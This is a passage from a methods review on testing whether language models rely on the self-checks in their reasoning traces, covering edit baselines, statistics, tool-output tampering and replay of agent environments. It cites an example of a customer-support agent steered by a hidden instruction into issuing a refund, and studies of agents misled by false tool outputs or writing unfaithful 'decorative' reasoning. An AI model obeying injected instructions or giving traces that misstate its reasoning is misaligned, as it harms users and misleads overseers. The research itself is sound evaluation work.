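Deleting a random line is less harsh but has other faults. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) reports that, in the early part of one set of traces, three language models labelled 44 per cent of steps as deductions, 33 per cent as planning and only 2 per cent as verification. Random deletions there mostly remove working that the solution may need, while checks tend to come later and often follow a complete result. This difference can bias the comparison in either direction. Losing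 a necessary deduction may change many answers, which makes checks look unimportant by comparison. But a model that continues freely after an early deletion has plenty of room to redo the work, which makes checks look more important than they are.

Truncation has the same problem. *ROM* (2026) describes a system that detects when a model is overthinking and cuts its reasoning short. The paper compares this system with two controls that ignore the content of the trace. One keeps the same proportion of every trace, matching the proportion the system kept overall. The other cuts at random points centred on that proportion. Accuracy was 6.7 to 16.0 points higher with the system than with the fixed cuts, and 9.5 to 21.3 points higher than with the random ones. The system's benefit therefore looked several points larger against random cuts, even though both controls kept about the same amount of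 text on average.

An edit may show little effect when it is compared with edits to other steps at matched positions. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) compared suppressing the steps that an attribution method ranked highest with suppressing other steps at matched positions. Among the 70 cases where the results differed, the difference was positive in 33 and negative in 37, about what chance would produce.

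### The paraphrase baseline

A *paraphrase baseline* rewords the tested passage without changing its meaning and measures how many answers change. The passage might be a check such as "17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, which makes 408." The paraphrase is in the same position as the original, which a matched edit can only approximate. But the check still works after rewording, so the baseline controls only for changes in wording.

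In *Compared to What?*, Yang and colleagues use this baseline for edits to prompts. In their opening example, swapping the patient's gender in 919 medical questions changed 14.9 per cent of DeepSeek-R1's answers. Paraphrasing one sentence changed 14.1 per cent, so most of the changes after the gender swap probably had nothing to do with gender.

In later experiments, Yang and colleagues measured the share of tokens each edit altered, then had GPT-5.2 reword the same text until it had altered nearly the same share, allowing up to 50 attempts. On one question, the flip rate rose from 6 to 14 per cent as the share of tokens altered by a harmless paraphrase rose from 5 to 60 per cent. A one-word edit would therefore look harmless beside a full rewrite simply because it changes less text.

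In these experiments, the effects of 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model could be distinguished from sampling noise, but only two of those could also be distinguished from the effects of paraphrasing. Both came from adding expressive language to the descriptions given to the smaller model. The other 12 included every combination with added hedging words like "maybe" and two with a gender swap. Comparing the edits only with unedited reruns would have produced 14 findings instead of two.

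Some of that drop may come from the tests rather than the baseline. The test against sampling noise checked whether the sampled answers differed at all, while the test against paraphrases used next-token probabilities or majority votes and checked whether the edit had a larger effect than the paraphrase. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say how much each difference contributed. Their paraphrases may also have occasionally changed the meaning, which would have made the baseline too strict. But the method could detect a large effect. When they swapped the patient's gender and asked whether the patient was male, 87 per cent of the smaller model's answers changed, 84 percentage points more than after a paraphrase.

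### Edits of equal strength

Two edits can alter the same number of words and still differ greatly in what they do to an argument. Le, Kurniawan and Lau (2026), in *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength*, rate edits from 0 to 3 by how far they should shift support between the answer options:

- 0: the meaning is the same, or the change doesn't touch the reasoning
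- 1: a small change that doesn't remove support for an option
- 2: support for an option clearly weakens, but doesn't move to another option
- 3: support clearly moves to another option

In the pencil trace, a reworded line 5 would score 0. Changing `True` to `False` would probably score 2, because it casts doubt on 399 without indicating another number. A check reporting that 17 × 24 is 418 would score 3 if the options included 409.

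Across 96 edited traces, a language model's ratings of edit strength correlated with a person's at 0.89. Embedding distance correlated with the person's ratings at −0.06 and the change in surprisal at −0.28, so neither can stand in for strength. Matching two edits for fluency by surprisal therefore doesn't match them for strength.

Le and colleagues then used the language model to rate an existing set of edits to single steps. More than half scored 0 or 1, and for most models fewer than one in ten scored 3. If answers stay the same after edits like these, the model may be ignoring its reasoning, or the edits may have been too weak to change the answers.

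The same ratings can be used to compare edits to questions and edits to traces at equal strength, which helps show how far the results of Yang and colleagues carry over. On a set of school science questions, the strongest edits changed 84 per cent of Llama-3-8B's answers when made to the question and 29 per cent when made to the trace. Across the four sets of questions, edits of strength 0 often changed more than 20 per cent of answers when made to the question, but very few when made to the trace.

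Traces need a paraphrase baseline too, because altering a check also alters its words. The numbers from the medical questions probably don't apply to traces, though. A changed prompt can send the model down a different path from its first line, whereas an edit late in a trace leaves the question and most of the working as they were, so paraphrases might explain a smaller share of the flips. But the edits that Le and colleagues rated left every other step in place, so later lines could still lead to the original answer. If the model writes a new continuation after the paraphrase, more answers may change. The baseline therefore has to be measured for the model and traces in question.

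Matching edits by strength is limited when the tested passage is a check, because it's hard to find another line that weakens support for 399 as much as `False` does without also questioning the result. Corrupting the subtraction in line 2 comes close, but it also supplies a wrong number. It may be best to rate every edit for strength, compare flip rates within each level, and state which levels contain only one kind of edit. Equal flip rates at equal strength would mean that the model treats checks like other text of the same relevance, though the checks could still affect its answer.

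Very strong edits are no better as tests than weak ones. *VERS* (2026) edited a model's activations to make it express doubt, and 35.1 per cent of the next paragraphs then opened with doubt, compared with 6.5 per cent after a random change of the same size. The edit was kept small because at larger sizes even the control edits suppressed doubt. Similarly, if matched edits to a trace already flip most answers, an edit to a check has little room to flip more.

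### Subtracting the matched edit

Suppose the researcher with 200 problems now adds a matched edit to each trace, and the answer differs from the original on 28 problems.

| Condition | Flips in 200 | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited rerun | 20 | 10% |
| Matched edit | 28 | 14% |
| Edit to the check | 36 | 18% |

The calculation is:

- excess after editing checks = 18 − 10 = 8 points
- excess after matched edits = 14 − 10 = 4 points
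- left for checking = 8 − 4 = 4 points

The base flip rate cancels out, so 18 − 14 gives the same result. The researcher still needs the unedited runs to see whether the matched edits disturbed anything.

If the two counts were independent, the standard error of the 4-point difference would be √(0.18 × 0.82/200 + 0.14 × 0.86/200), or about 3.7 points. The 95 per cent interval would run from about −3 to 11 points, so the data are consistent both with a model that does not use its checks and with one that depends on them heavily.

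The direct comparison between the two edits tests whether checking itself mattered, and the difference isn't significant. Comparing each edit separately with the unedited runs could wrongly suggest that only edits to checks have an effect. The edit to the check differs from the unedited runs by a significant 8 points (interval about 1 to 15), while the matched edit differs by a nonsignificant 4 points (interval about −2 to 10).

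To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of 4 points at the 5 per cent level, the researcher needs this many problems:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.18 × 0.82 + 0.14 × 0.86) / 0.04² ≈ 1,300

Pairing helps a great deal if the same problems tend to flip under both edits. If 20 problems flipped under both, 16 only after the edit to the check, and 8 only after the matched edit, the standard error would fall to 2.4 points and just under 600 problems would be enough.

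Counting only flips to a predicted answer can also reduce the sample size needed. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) describes interventions with known target answers and counts a flip only if the model gives the target. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) similarly works out the right answer after a value in the problem changes, and adds a separate edit that preserves the meaning. In the pencil example, a check might report that 17 × 24 is 418. A model that uses the check should answer 409, which it can't copy because that number doesn't appear in the edited text. Suppose 16 of the 200 answers become the target after edits to checks and 2 do after matched edits. The difference is 7 points with a standard error of 2.0, much clearer than the earlier difference of 4 points with a standard error of 3.7. The measure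 misses cases where the model notices the disagreement, recalculates and keeps 399.

### Did the edit do what it was meant to do?

An edit meant to corrupt a check may leave it correct, as when an editor asked to introduce an error only changes "makes 408" to "gives 408". A matched edit may also damage the argument by accident. An audit of the edits can show how often each problem occurs.

Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) provide a good model for such an audit in *FaithformBench*. They tested whether systems that translate mathematical reasoning into a formal language that a computer can verify preserve errors in that reasoning. They had a language model alter 12,784 valid reasoning steps to make them invalid. Three other models rated, on average, 97.8 per cent of the alterations effective.

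Four people labelled 219 of the pairs and agreed with one of the judges, GPT-5.2, on 95.9 per cent. GPT-5.2 was stricter in seven of the nine disagreements, so the failure rate of 2.2 per cent is more likely too high than too low. Excluding every failed alteration changed Cornish and colleagues' main measure by at most 0.01. Agreement with GPT-5.2 was lowest, at 90 per cent, on the grade-school problems, which many trace experiments also use.

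An audit of edited checks has to cover the matched edits too, because unequal failure rates bias the comparison. Suppose 30 of the 200 edits to checks made no substantive change and flipped answers only at the base rate of 10 per cent. Those 30 would account for 3 of the 36 flips, leaving 33 among the other 170 edits, a flip rate of 19.4 per cent rather than 18. If the matched edits all worked, the experiment's estimate of 4 percentage points would understate the effect of checking by about 1.4 points.

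Some checks on an edit can be done without a judge. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) discards a rewritten text if it is identical to the original or if its word count falls outside 0.75 to 1.30 times the original's. For the pencil trace, a program could recompute every product in the edited lines and confirm that only the intended one is wrong.

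Discarding edits changes which problems remain, though. Rastogi ran eight automatic checks on the edited profiles before showing them to the models. In one set of runs, only 387 of 1,204 attempted cases remained, and these were skewed towards questions that the models had answered correctly the first time. Running the checks first at least stops the models' answers to the edited prompts from influencing what gets discarded. If one edit to a problem fails, the researcher should drop that problem from every condition.

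### The sham edit

To apply the sham edit described earlier to a check, the researcher cuts the trace just before the check, puts the check back word for word and lets the model continue. *Answer Engineering* (2026) explains that this should have no effect because the model's next words depend only on the text before them, so the same text gives the same distribution of continuations.

When a sham edit changes the answers, a likely cause is the conversion of text into tokens. If software turns a trace into text, edits it and converts it back, a line break or number may become different tokens that look the same on screen. The cut might also remove the marker that signals to the model that it is still reasoning. Comparing the token lists before and after the sham edit reveals both faults without generating any new text.

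Flip counts are much less sensitive. With 200 problems and a base flip rate of 10 per cent, the difference in flip rate between sham edits and reruns has a standard error of 3 points, so the researcher would probably miss a fault that adds 5 points. The test is far more sensitive on a server set up to give identical output every time, because the continuation after a sham edit should match the original word for word.

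### Threats and controls

| Threat | Control | What the control leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Answers vary between runs | Fresh unedited rollouts from the same prefix | Whether an excess of flips has anything to do with checking |
| The procedure alters the trace | Sham edit and a comparison of tokens | How the model reacts to the words of the real edit |
| Any similar edit would change answers | Matched edits to several nearby lines that do no checking | Differences in fluency or strength that nobody measured |
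| The wording matters more than the check | Paraphrase of the check with a similar share of tokens changed | Whether the paraphrase changed the meaning slightly |
| The edit is too weak or fails | Strength ratings and an audit of both kinds of edit | Errors by the judge, and bias from discarded problems |
| The inserted text is off-policy | Replacement text the model writes itself after the same prefix | Whether the model runs the check again later |
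| A forced answer cuts the reasoning short | Free rollouts from the same cut | Whether later text corrected an error or just finished the calculation |
| The model copies the answer from the trace | The check and the answer statement varied separately | Other lines that imply the answer |
| The model can answer from the question alone | Question-only accuracy | Whether the model uses the trace on problems it can't solve alone |
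| Software misreads the answer | Answers in a standard form, flips read by a person | What unfinished outputs would have said |
| Another step does the same job | All the checks in a trace edited together | Which of them mattered |
| A new tool output contradicts the program state | A changed state that really produces that output | Other effects of the changed state |

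## What changes when the trace contains tool calls?

In the pencil trace, the Python interpreter writes the output of `print(17*24 - 9 == 399)`, so replacing `True` with something else doesn't change any text the model wrote. The validity of the edit depends on whether the tool could have returned the new text.

Code that checks whether 17 × 24 − 9 equals 399 can only print `True`, and the code is in the model's context. A model given `False` may therefore reasonably treat it as an interpreter error and keep 399. The problem is smaller for tools whose results the model can't predict from the call. A search engine can return the wrong page and an object detector can miss an object, so either could really produce a false output.

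### Orphaned calls and leftover state

If a researcher deletes a tool's output but keeps the call, the trace contains an *orphaned call*, a request with no reply. The model may then make up an output or repeat the call, and some servers may reject the trace as malformed. Deleting both the call and the output avoids this. The researcher can also replace the output with a message saying that the call did not run. *ToolGate* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses such a message in agents that answer questions about images. A controller decides before each call whether the tool should run, and if not, the agent receives a fixed message instead of the output.

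Tool calls can also create state that the text doesn't show. Suppose the model runs `total = 17*24 - 9` in one call and `print(total == 399)` in the next, and the researcher deletes the first call from the trace. If the interpreter keeps running, `total` still exists and the check prints `True`, even though the edited trace never defines `total`. If the researcher restarts the interpreter and runs only the remaining call, Python raises a `NameError`. The same deletion could therefore give opposite results depending on whether the interpreter is restarted.

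Some tool calls have effects that cannot be undone. An agent that can issue refunds might issue a hundred of them over a hundred rollouts. Even a check can have side effects, for example when a test suite writes files that change its next run. Shah leaves tools with real side effects out of scope and uses mocked tools in demonstrations.

### Restoring the environment

For a fair comparison, two continuations need to start from the same files, variables and database contents as well as the same text. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, call an environment *forkable* if a researcher can save and restore its state, and any fixed sequence of actions up to a stated length then gives the same distribution of results as it would from the original state. They use forking to train agents that repair software. At up to four points in a run, they restore the saved state,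 have the agent take a different action and let it finish. They credit the original action with the difference between the two outcomes (pass or fail).

In real software, test results can vary between runs because tests can depend on the time, random seeds or outside services. Li and colleagues ran the known solution to every candidate task three times, with different seeds and test orders, and dropped tasks whose results varied. This removed 6.8 per cent of the candidates from one collection and 9.4 per cent from another. They also froze the versions of software packages and recorded web requests so they could replay the responses.

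The filter's three runs catch only the most unstable tasks. A test suite that fails at random in one run in 20 gives three identical results about 86 per cent of the time. The filter also runs the finished solution, whereas an agent usually runs its checks on half-finished code. Li and colleagues acknowledge that some randomness remains and that averaging over more continuations doesn't remove a systematic replay error. If the restored copy always lacks a file that the original had, every continuation from it will have the same fault.

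The choice of alternative action also affects the result. Of the 20,000 forks that Li and colleagues logged, 12 per cent used an alternative that was immediately invalid. A study of verification that used such forks would compare a working check with a broken command, and so overstate the check's value.

Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, use a similar method for agents that search for passages, read them, verify claims and then answer. They save the state before a decision, run the agent's chosen action from one copy and an alternative from another, and have the same frozen model finish both. They pick the alternative using only the text before the decision, so it can't depend on the action it is compared with. An action's score is relative to the available alternatives, so a verification call that scores zero may still be useful but no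 better than another search.

To audit the restoration, Meng and colleagues restored states 20,480 times on one set of questions and 19,456 times on another, and compared every listed field and the next tool output. They found no mismatches, which puts the error rate below about 0.015 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. But this was a relatively easy case because the search service was local and always broke ties the same way. They note that live services and irreversible actions would need isolation or an emulator, and that the audit covers only the fields they listed.

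They also reduce noise by giving both branches the same random numbers where possible. If Y₁ and Y₂ are the final scores of the two branches, then:

Var(Y₁ − Y₂) = Var(Y₁) + Var(Y₂) − 2 Cov(Y₁, Y₂)

Suppose one branch succeeds 90 per cent of the time and the other 80 per cent. With independent random numbers, the variance of the difference is 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25. If shared random numbers make the weaker branch succeed only when the stronger one does, the covariance is 0.08 and the variance falls to 0.09, so the researcher needs about a third as many pairs. The actual reduction will probably be smaller, because the two texts soon diverge and the same random number is then used to choose between different words. Shah considers this kind of coupling difficult for language models and leaves it for later work.

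To save computation, Meng and colleagues replay only some decisions and predict the value of the rest:

estimated value = d + (S/q) × (D − d)

Here d is the prediction, q is the probability of replaying the decision, D is the difference between the branches, and S is 1 if the decision was replayed and 0 if it wasn't. With d = 0.2, q = 0.25 and D = 1, the estimate is 3.4 in a quarter of cases and 0.2 in the rest, which averages to 1. In an artificial environment with 2,000 decision points of known value, the correction cut the typical error from 0.116 to 0.067 after averaging over 256 repetitions. The formula could therefore help estimate the average value of many checks, but a single estimate of 3.4 gives almost no information about one check.

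### Causal Agent Replay

*Causal Agent Replay* is Shah's open-source tool for finding the step that caused an agent's failure. It treats a run as a series of states, actions and tool results that ends in an outcome score between 0 and 1. The researcher changes something at one step and lets the agent continue from there many times. The tool offers five interventions, shown here on the pencil trace:

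| Intervention | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| `do_resample` | The model chooses its action again from the same state | The model writes something new in place of the Python call |
| `do_action` | The researcher dictates the action | `print(17*24)` replaces the check |
| `do_observation` | The researcher replaces the tool's result | `True` becomes `False` |
| `do_context` | The researcher edits the earlier history | 408 in line 1 becomes 418 |
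| `do_policy` | Another model takes over | A different model writes everything from line 3 onwards |

Shah calls `do_resample` the null intervention because it redraws the action from the same model in the same state and changes nothing else. It is like resampling a sentence, except that the unit is a whole action. If the outcome varies a lot across redraws, the run was sensitive to the action taken at that step.

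As noted earlier, redrawing the later steps as well can make an irrelevant early step look decisive. Shah's example is a customer-support agent that receives a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. Suppose the agent decides to refund in 40 per cent of runs and always carries out its decision. Starting from a run that ended in a refund, redrawing each step would give these results (the percentages are invented):

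| Step redrawn | Runs that end in a refund | Change from the observed run |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 40% | −60 points |
| Decide to refund | 40% | −60 points |
| Issue the refund | 100% | 0 |
| Write the confirmation | 100% | 0 |

The lookup contained no error, but redrawing it gives the agent another chance to decide. Shah's *point-of-commitment rule* therefore selects the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval excluding zero. Here that step is the decision, the last point at which choosing again could have prevented the refund.

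The step this rule selects can change with the number of rollouts. Suppose the agent backs out 5 per cent of the time at the step that issues the refund. A standard bootstrap interval for that step's effect excludes zero once at least four rollouts end without a refund, which happens about 2 per cent of the time with 20 rollouts and 99 per cent with 200. The rule would nearly always select the decision in the smaller experiment and the issuing step in the larger one, although the agent behaves the same way in both. Researchers can avoid this by reporting the effect of every step and setting a minimum effect size in advance, such as ten percentage points.

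The rule also tends to select late checks. If a run ends in a wrong answer and redrawing its last check sometimes corrects the answer, the rule selects that check even if the error came from a multiplication ten steps earlier. This locates the last step where the run could have been corrected, but it doesn't identify the original mistake.

### Splitting the blame between two steps

A wrong answer gets past a check only when the model makes an error and the check misses it. Shah handles such joint failures with the *Shapley value*, a method from game theory for dividing a result among those who produced it. Let v(S) be the share of runs that fail when the steps in the set S stay fixed and the agent resamples the others. A step's Shapley value is the average increase in v from adding that step to S, taken over all possible orders of adding the steps.

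Shah tested this on a synthetic model with three steps, which fails only if the first two both go wrong. The exact total effect is 0.91, which implies that each of those steps goes wrong 30 per cent of the time when redrawn. So:

- v(no steps kept) = 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09
- v(first step kept) = v(second step kept) = 0.30
- v(both kept) = 1

Keeping the first step adds 0.30 − 0.09 = 0.21 if it comes before the second, and 1 − 0.30 = 0.70 if it comes after. The average is 0.455, and by symmetry the second step also gets 0.455. Shah's estimates for the three steps were 0.44, 0.45 and about 0, which sum to 0.909.

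Redrawing one step at a time would give the first step an effect of 0.91 and the second 0.70. These sum to 1.61, far more than the total effect, and the point-of-commitment rule would select only the second step even though both are equally responsible.

The Shapley calculation can produce unrealistic traces when steps depend on each other, because it needs runs in which the agent redraws an early step while a later one stays as recorded. If the original run computed 409 and then ran `print(17*24 - 9 == 409)`, the calculation may pair that check with a new trace that has correctly reached 399. The check then tests a number that appears nowhere else in the trace, and the model would be unlikely to write it there. This problem doesn't arise in Shah's synthetic model, where the steps are independent.

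Shah validated the estimators only on synthetic models of this kind, with planted causes. These tests show that the estimators work as designed, but not that they find the right step in a long run with real tools. Shah was motivated by the poor performance of language models asked to pick out the faulty step from a transcript, which get it right only about 14 per cent of the time on an existing benchmark. The synthetic tests don't show how far *Causal Agent Replay* would improve on that figure.

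### Forced answers before and after a call

Forcing the model to answer just before a tool call and again just after the tool's output shows whether the output changed its immediate answer. Liu and colleagues did this for 15,782 calls by an agent based on Qwen3-VL-30B, using five sets of image questions. The tools included text recognition, object detection and cropping. The forced answer went from wrong to right in 11.8 per cent of calls, went from right to wrong in 9.9 per cent, and stayed the same in 78.3 per cent.

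Calls in the last group may still confirm a correct answer or help later, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss delayed benefits. Their controller provides better evidence that many calls add little, because it cut the average number of executed calls per question from 2.73 to 1.02 with little change in average accuracy.

Wrong tool outputs explain some of the harmful calls. The researchers sampled 1,000 calls and had a vision-language model judge whether each output matched the image. The model could judge 802 of them. In 309 of these, the output was wrong but the forced answer before the call was right. After 43 of those 309 calls (13.9 per cent), the forced answer was wrong. This figure is rough, since two runs of the annotation disagreed on 35 per cent of the calls. Forced answers also fluctuate by themselves, so the 13.9 per cent should be compared with the rate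 at which correct answers turn wrong after a correct output.

A more controlled experiment produced a much larger effect. Liu and colleagues took photographs containing a known object and inserted a text report that the detector had not found it. The agent's probability of saying that the object was visible was 0.993 after a report that agreed with the photograph and 0.142 after the false one. Instructing the agent to distrust outputs that contradict the image raised the second figure to 0.461. A real detector might give such a false report, and it contradicts the exact fact being asked about, whereas many of the 309 wrong outputs may have mattered less to the question.

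### False outputs and missing outputs

Most experiments with false tool outputs corrupt the result of a calculation or search rather than a check. In the pencil problem, this would mean having `print(17*24)` return 418. These experiments test whether an agent checks its tools, not whether it responds to the result of a check.

*Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) adds a control that many studies lack, a condition in which tool calls return no evidence. It keeps the agent's instructions and available actions the same across this condition and two others, in which calls return true or misleading outputs. In a small trial with a calculator and grade-school word problems, Qwen2.5-7B got 83 per cent right with true outputs, 52 per cent with none and 14 per cent with misleading ones. Of the 69-point fall between true and misleading outputs, 31 points came from lacking a working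 calculator and 38 from the false numbers. Without the no-evidence condition, the whole fall might seem to come from the false numbers.

The effect also depends on how long the false outputs continue. On questions that need several documents, the same model's answers scored 44.8 for overlap with the correct answer when retrieval worked, 22.3 with no evidence, and 4.7 when every retrieval was misleading. The model scored 39.1 when only the early evidence was misleading and later calls could return the truth. GPT-4o, a stronger model, fell from 65.8 to 2.8 when every retrieval was misleading. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may be harder to mislead.

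Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi (2026), in *When Tools Lie*, tested two more recent models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, on 31 mathematics problems. A hidden program replaced at most one tool result per run with a plausible wrong one. The agents worked under four arrangements:

| Arrangement | Haiku 4.5, correct after a false output | Sonnet 5, correct after a false output |
|---|---|---|
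| No verification step provided | 21 of 29 (72.4%) | 22 of 27 (81.5%) |
| Compulsory request to reconsider | 28 of 28 (100%) | 27 of 27 (100%) |
| Optional review by a fresh copy of the model | 23 of 29 (79.3%) | 20 of 25 (80.0%) |
| Optional check by a different method | 23 of 29 (79.3%) | 22 of 26 (84.6%) |

Without false outputs and without a verification step, both models answered every graded problem correctly. The compulsory request seems to have undone all the harm from the false outputs, but the reason is unclear. Only one call per run returned a false result, so any further call returned a true one. Of the 55 graded runs with the compulsory request, 11 repeated the same call and 39 made a different one. Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi note that some of these agents may have recovered without suspecting the first result, and that the problems were easy enough to solve without tools.

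They repeated the first arrangement twice more on 15 problems, which gave 60 combinations of problem, model and condition. The outcome varied between runs in three of these, all among the 30 with a false output. Results with a false output may therefore need more repeats than ordinary ones.

### Trials that the false output never reached

Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi assigned a false tool output to 248 trials. They excluded 27 in which the agent never called the tool, leaving 221 in which it received the false output. The counts in the table imply that 8 of the excluded trials were Haiku's and 19 were Sonnet's.

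This exclusion is reasonable for measuring the effect of a false output. The run is the same as an ordinary one until the false output arrives, so it can't have influenced whether the agent called the tool. The fair comparison is with ordinary runs that also called the tool. Comparing with all ordinary runs could bias the result if agents skip the tool on easier problems, although it makes little difference here because accuracy without false outputs was 100 per cent.

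Because of the exclusion, the percentages cover only problems where the false output reached the model. Sonnet with no verification step had 27 of these and lost 18.5 points on them. If it solved the other four, its accuracy over all 31 would be 83.9 per cent, a loss of 16.1 points. The set of remaining problems also differs between arrangements, so the researchers based their significance tests on problems shared by both arrangements.

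Selecting cases by what the agent does after the false output is much riskier. Under the optional review, agents that checked in some way were right in 37 of 37 cases, and those that didn't were right in 6 of 17. This 65-point difference doesn't establish the effect of checking, because the agents chose when to check and may have done so mainly when the error was easy to see.

Tao and Yin (2026), in *When Tools Silently Lie*, handle unreached runs differently. They tested agents that answer questions about small data tables, using a program that runs the real tool and then alters its output while leaving the table unchanged. They calculate success over all runs, and rates of behaviour, such as how often agents check, only over runs that received an altered output. This is how three agent frameworks performed on 118 tasks with the same underlying model:

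| Framework | Success, true outputs | Success, altered outputs | Fall | Runs reached | Implied fall per reached run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 99% | 67% | 32 points | 86% | 37 points |
| smolagents | 98% | 59% | 39 points | 74% | 53 points |
| AutoGen | 92% | 66% | 26 points | 86% | 30 points |

The last column divides the fall by the share of runs reached, assuming the other runs lost nothing. This widens the gap between the first two frameworks from 7 to 16 points. The overall fall shows how much harm a faulty tool would do in use, and the fall per reached run shows how much an agent depends on the tool's output after receiving it.

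Tao and Yin also compared verification with trying again, on the same tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5. In the runs with altered outputs, the model succeeded 89 per cent of the time with a single attempt, 100 per cent with a second attempt made without seeing the first answer, and 90 per cent with a second pass in which it was told to verify the first answer. Much of the gap between the last two could come from scoring, because in a human audit of 20 tasks, the automatic scorer gave the verification condition 80 per cent and the human annotators gave it 100. As in the mathematics study, the program altered only one output, so the model could obtain the true data on a second attempt whether or not it was trying to check anything.

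When Tao and Yin let the program alter later outputs too, they found 101 runs in which the agent checked and still gave the wrong answer. In 78 of them, every follow-up check also returned altered data. Those agents didn't ignore their checks, which had confirmed the error. The other 23 runs included at least one unaltered check, but an automatic comparison could match its output to the correct answer in only one case. The 101 runs therefore provide almost no evidence that agents disregard a check that exposes a mistake.

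### Testing the Python check

A sound test of the Python check starts with traces in which the model itself reached a result and then wrote a check. In some of these traces, the result should be wrong, as in 17 × 24 = 418 and 418 − 9 = 409, followed by `print(17*24 - 9 == 409)`. Running this check outputs `False`, so the researcher doesn't have to invent that output. Current models rarely make mistakes this simple, so a real study would need harder problems. The researcher should also record how many runs contain no check.

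The researcher saves the interpreter's state once the call has run, then shows the model one of three outputs and lets it continue freely with a working interpreter. In an invented example, the shares of final answers that are correct (399) might be:

| Output shown to the model | Result was wrong before the check (409) | Result was right before the check (399) |
|---|---|---|
| Real output | 70% (`False`) | 99% (`True`) |
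| "Execution timed out" | 25% | 98% |
| Opposite output | 12% (`True`) | 90% (`False`) |

The most useful comparison is between the first two rows of the middle column. Python could return either output, and the 45-point difference is what the check's verdict adds to what the model would have done without it. The timeout has to recur whenever the model repeats the check, or the model will get the real verdict on its second attempt. The researcher should also time out a nearby call that checks nothing, in case an error message by itself makes the model more careful or more confused.

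The bottom row is harder to interpret because Python would never print those outputs for that code. If the model keeps its answer, it may have ignored the check or seen that the output was impossible. A better version hides the calculation in a function that the model calls, such as `check_total(399)`. The researcher could alter this function so that it really returns `False`. The output would then match the environment, and a repeated call would give the same result. If the model opened the function and found the fault, that would be real verification rather than a flaw in the experiment.

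In all conditions, the researcher should also record whether the model recalculates after seeing the output. Forcing the model to answer both before and after the output would show whether the verdict immediately affects its answer.

An experiment would need only about 16 wrong-result traces per condition, with one rollout each, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 45-point difference at the 5 per cent significance level. It would need about 350 to have the same chance of detecting a fall from 70 to 60 per cent. The gain in ordinary use also depends on how often the model has a wrong result and checks it. If it has a wrong result in 10 per cent of runs and writes a check in 60 per cent of those, a verdict that adds 45 points in the checked runs raises overall accuracy by 0.10 × 0.60 × 45, or 2.7 points.

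## What have edit experiments shown about verification steps?

Edit experiments have shown that a language model sometimes gives a wrong answer even when its context contains a correct check. They haven't shown how often this happens or that checks in general have no effect, although several papers lean towards the second conclusion. Most of the evidence that checks are useless comes from traces with no error left to catch, or from tests that made the model answer before it could respond to the edit.

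### Decorative steps and the true-thinking score

Zhao and colleagues combine the necessity and sufficiency of a step in a *true-thinking score*:

true-thinking score = ½ × (|necessity| + |sufficiency|)

Necessity and sufficiency are both differences in the probability the model gives its own final answer when it is prompted with "The final result is" straight after the step. Necessity is measured with the earlier text intact, and sufficiency with that text corrupted. The researchers corrupt a sentence by shifting its numbers by up to 3, and they delete the tested step if it has no numbers.

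A *decorative* step has a score near zero. The main figures count a sentence as decorative if it scores 0.005 or less, meaning that corrupting it changed the answer's probability by at most half a percentage point, averaged over the two conditions. On a standard set of competition mathematics problems, this group included nearly 60 per cent of the sentences written by Qwen3.6-35B, about 35 per cent of those by Kimi-K2.6 (a model with a trillion parameters) and nearly 30 per cent of those by Nemotron3-Super-120B. Zhao and colleagues conclude that models write many steps they don't use, including some self-checks, so a trace may not be a reliable guide to how the model reached its answer.

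These percentages cover all sentences, not just checks. The researchers sorted the low-scoring sentences by type, using cue words such as "check" and "verify", and found that most were calculations. This breakdown gives the share of low-scoring sentences that are checks. It doesn't give the share of checks that score low, which is needed to tell whether checks are more decorative than other sentences.

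A low score also has two opposite explanations. Suppose the numbers before the check in the pencil trace are wrong, and the check correctly arrives at 399 (the percentages are invented):

| What the model does | Answers 399, check intact | Answers 399, check corrupted | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the check | 95% | 10% | 85 points |
| Ignores the check and follows the wrong numbers | 3% | 2% | 1 point |
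| Works out 399 from the question | 98% | 97% | 1 point |

The second model's check is decorative in the worrying sense, while the third model doesn't need a check. They have the same score, so only the underlying probabilities would distinguish them.

One of the published examples probably belongs in the third row. A model simplifies a trigonometric expression to cot x and then checks the result. Corrupting the check changed the probability of "cot x" by less than one part in 100 billion, whether or not the earlier text was also corrupted. But the researchers corrupt earlier text only by changing its numbers, and the derivation before the check already ends in "cot x", which contains no numbers. The answer therefore stayed in the supposedly corrupted trace, where the model could copy it. In another example, a trace gives the side of an octagon as 4.14, recomputes it to seven decimal places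 and gets 4.14 again. Every sentence of that recheck scored below 0.005. Because the recheck only confirms the earlier value, its necessity should be close to zero even if the model uses its checks perfectly.

The score gives checks something to catch, and it varies little between runs because it uses probabilities rather than sampled answers. Its main weakness is that it forces an answer, so a sentence such as "Let me verify this" gets almost no credit for the checking it leads to.

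### Steering a model towards its own check

Zhao and colleagues also tried to make models use steps they were ignoring. They averaged the model's internal activations over steps scoring at least 0.9, subtracted the average for steps scoring zero, and added the difference to the activations of a chosen step at one layer of the network. If the score reflects a real internal property of the model, adding this difference should make the model attend to the step.

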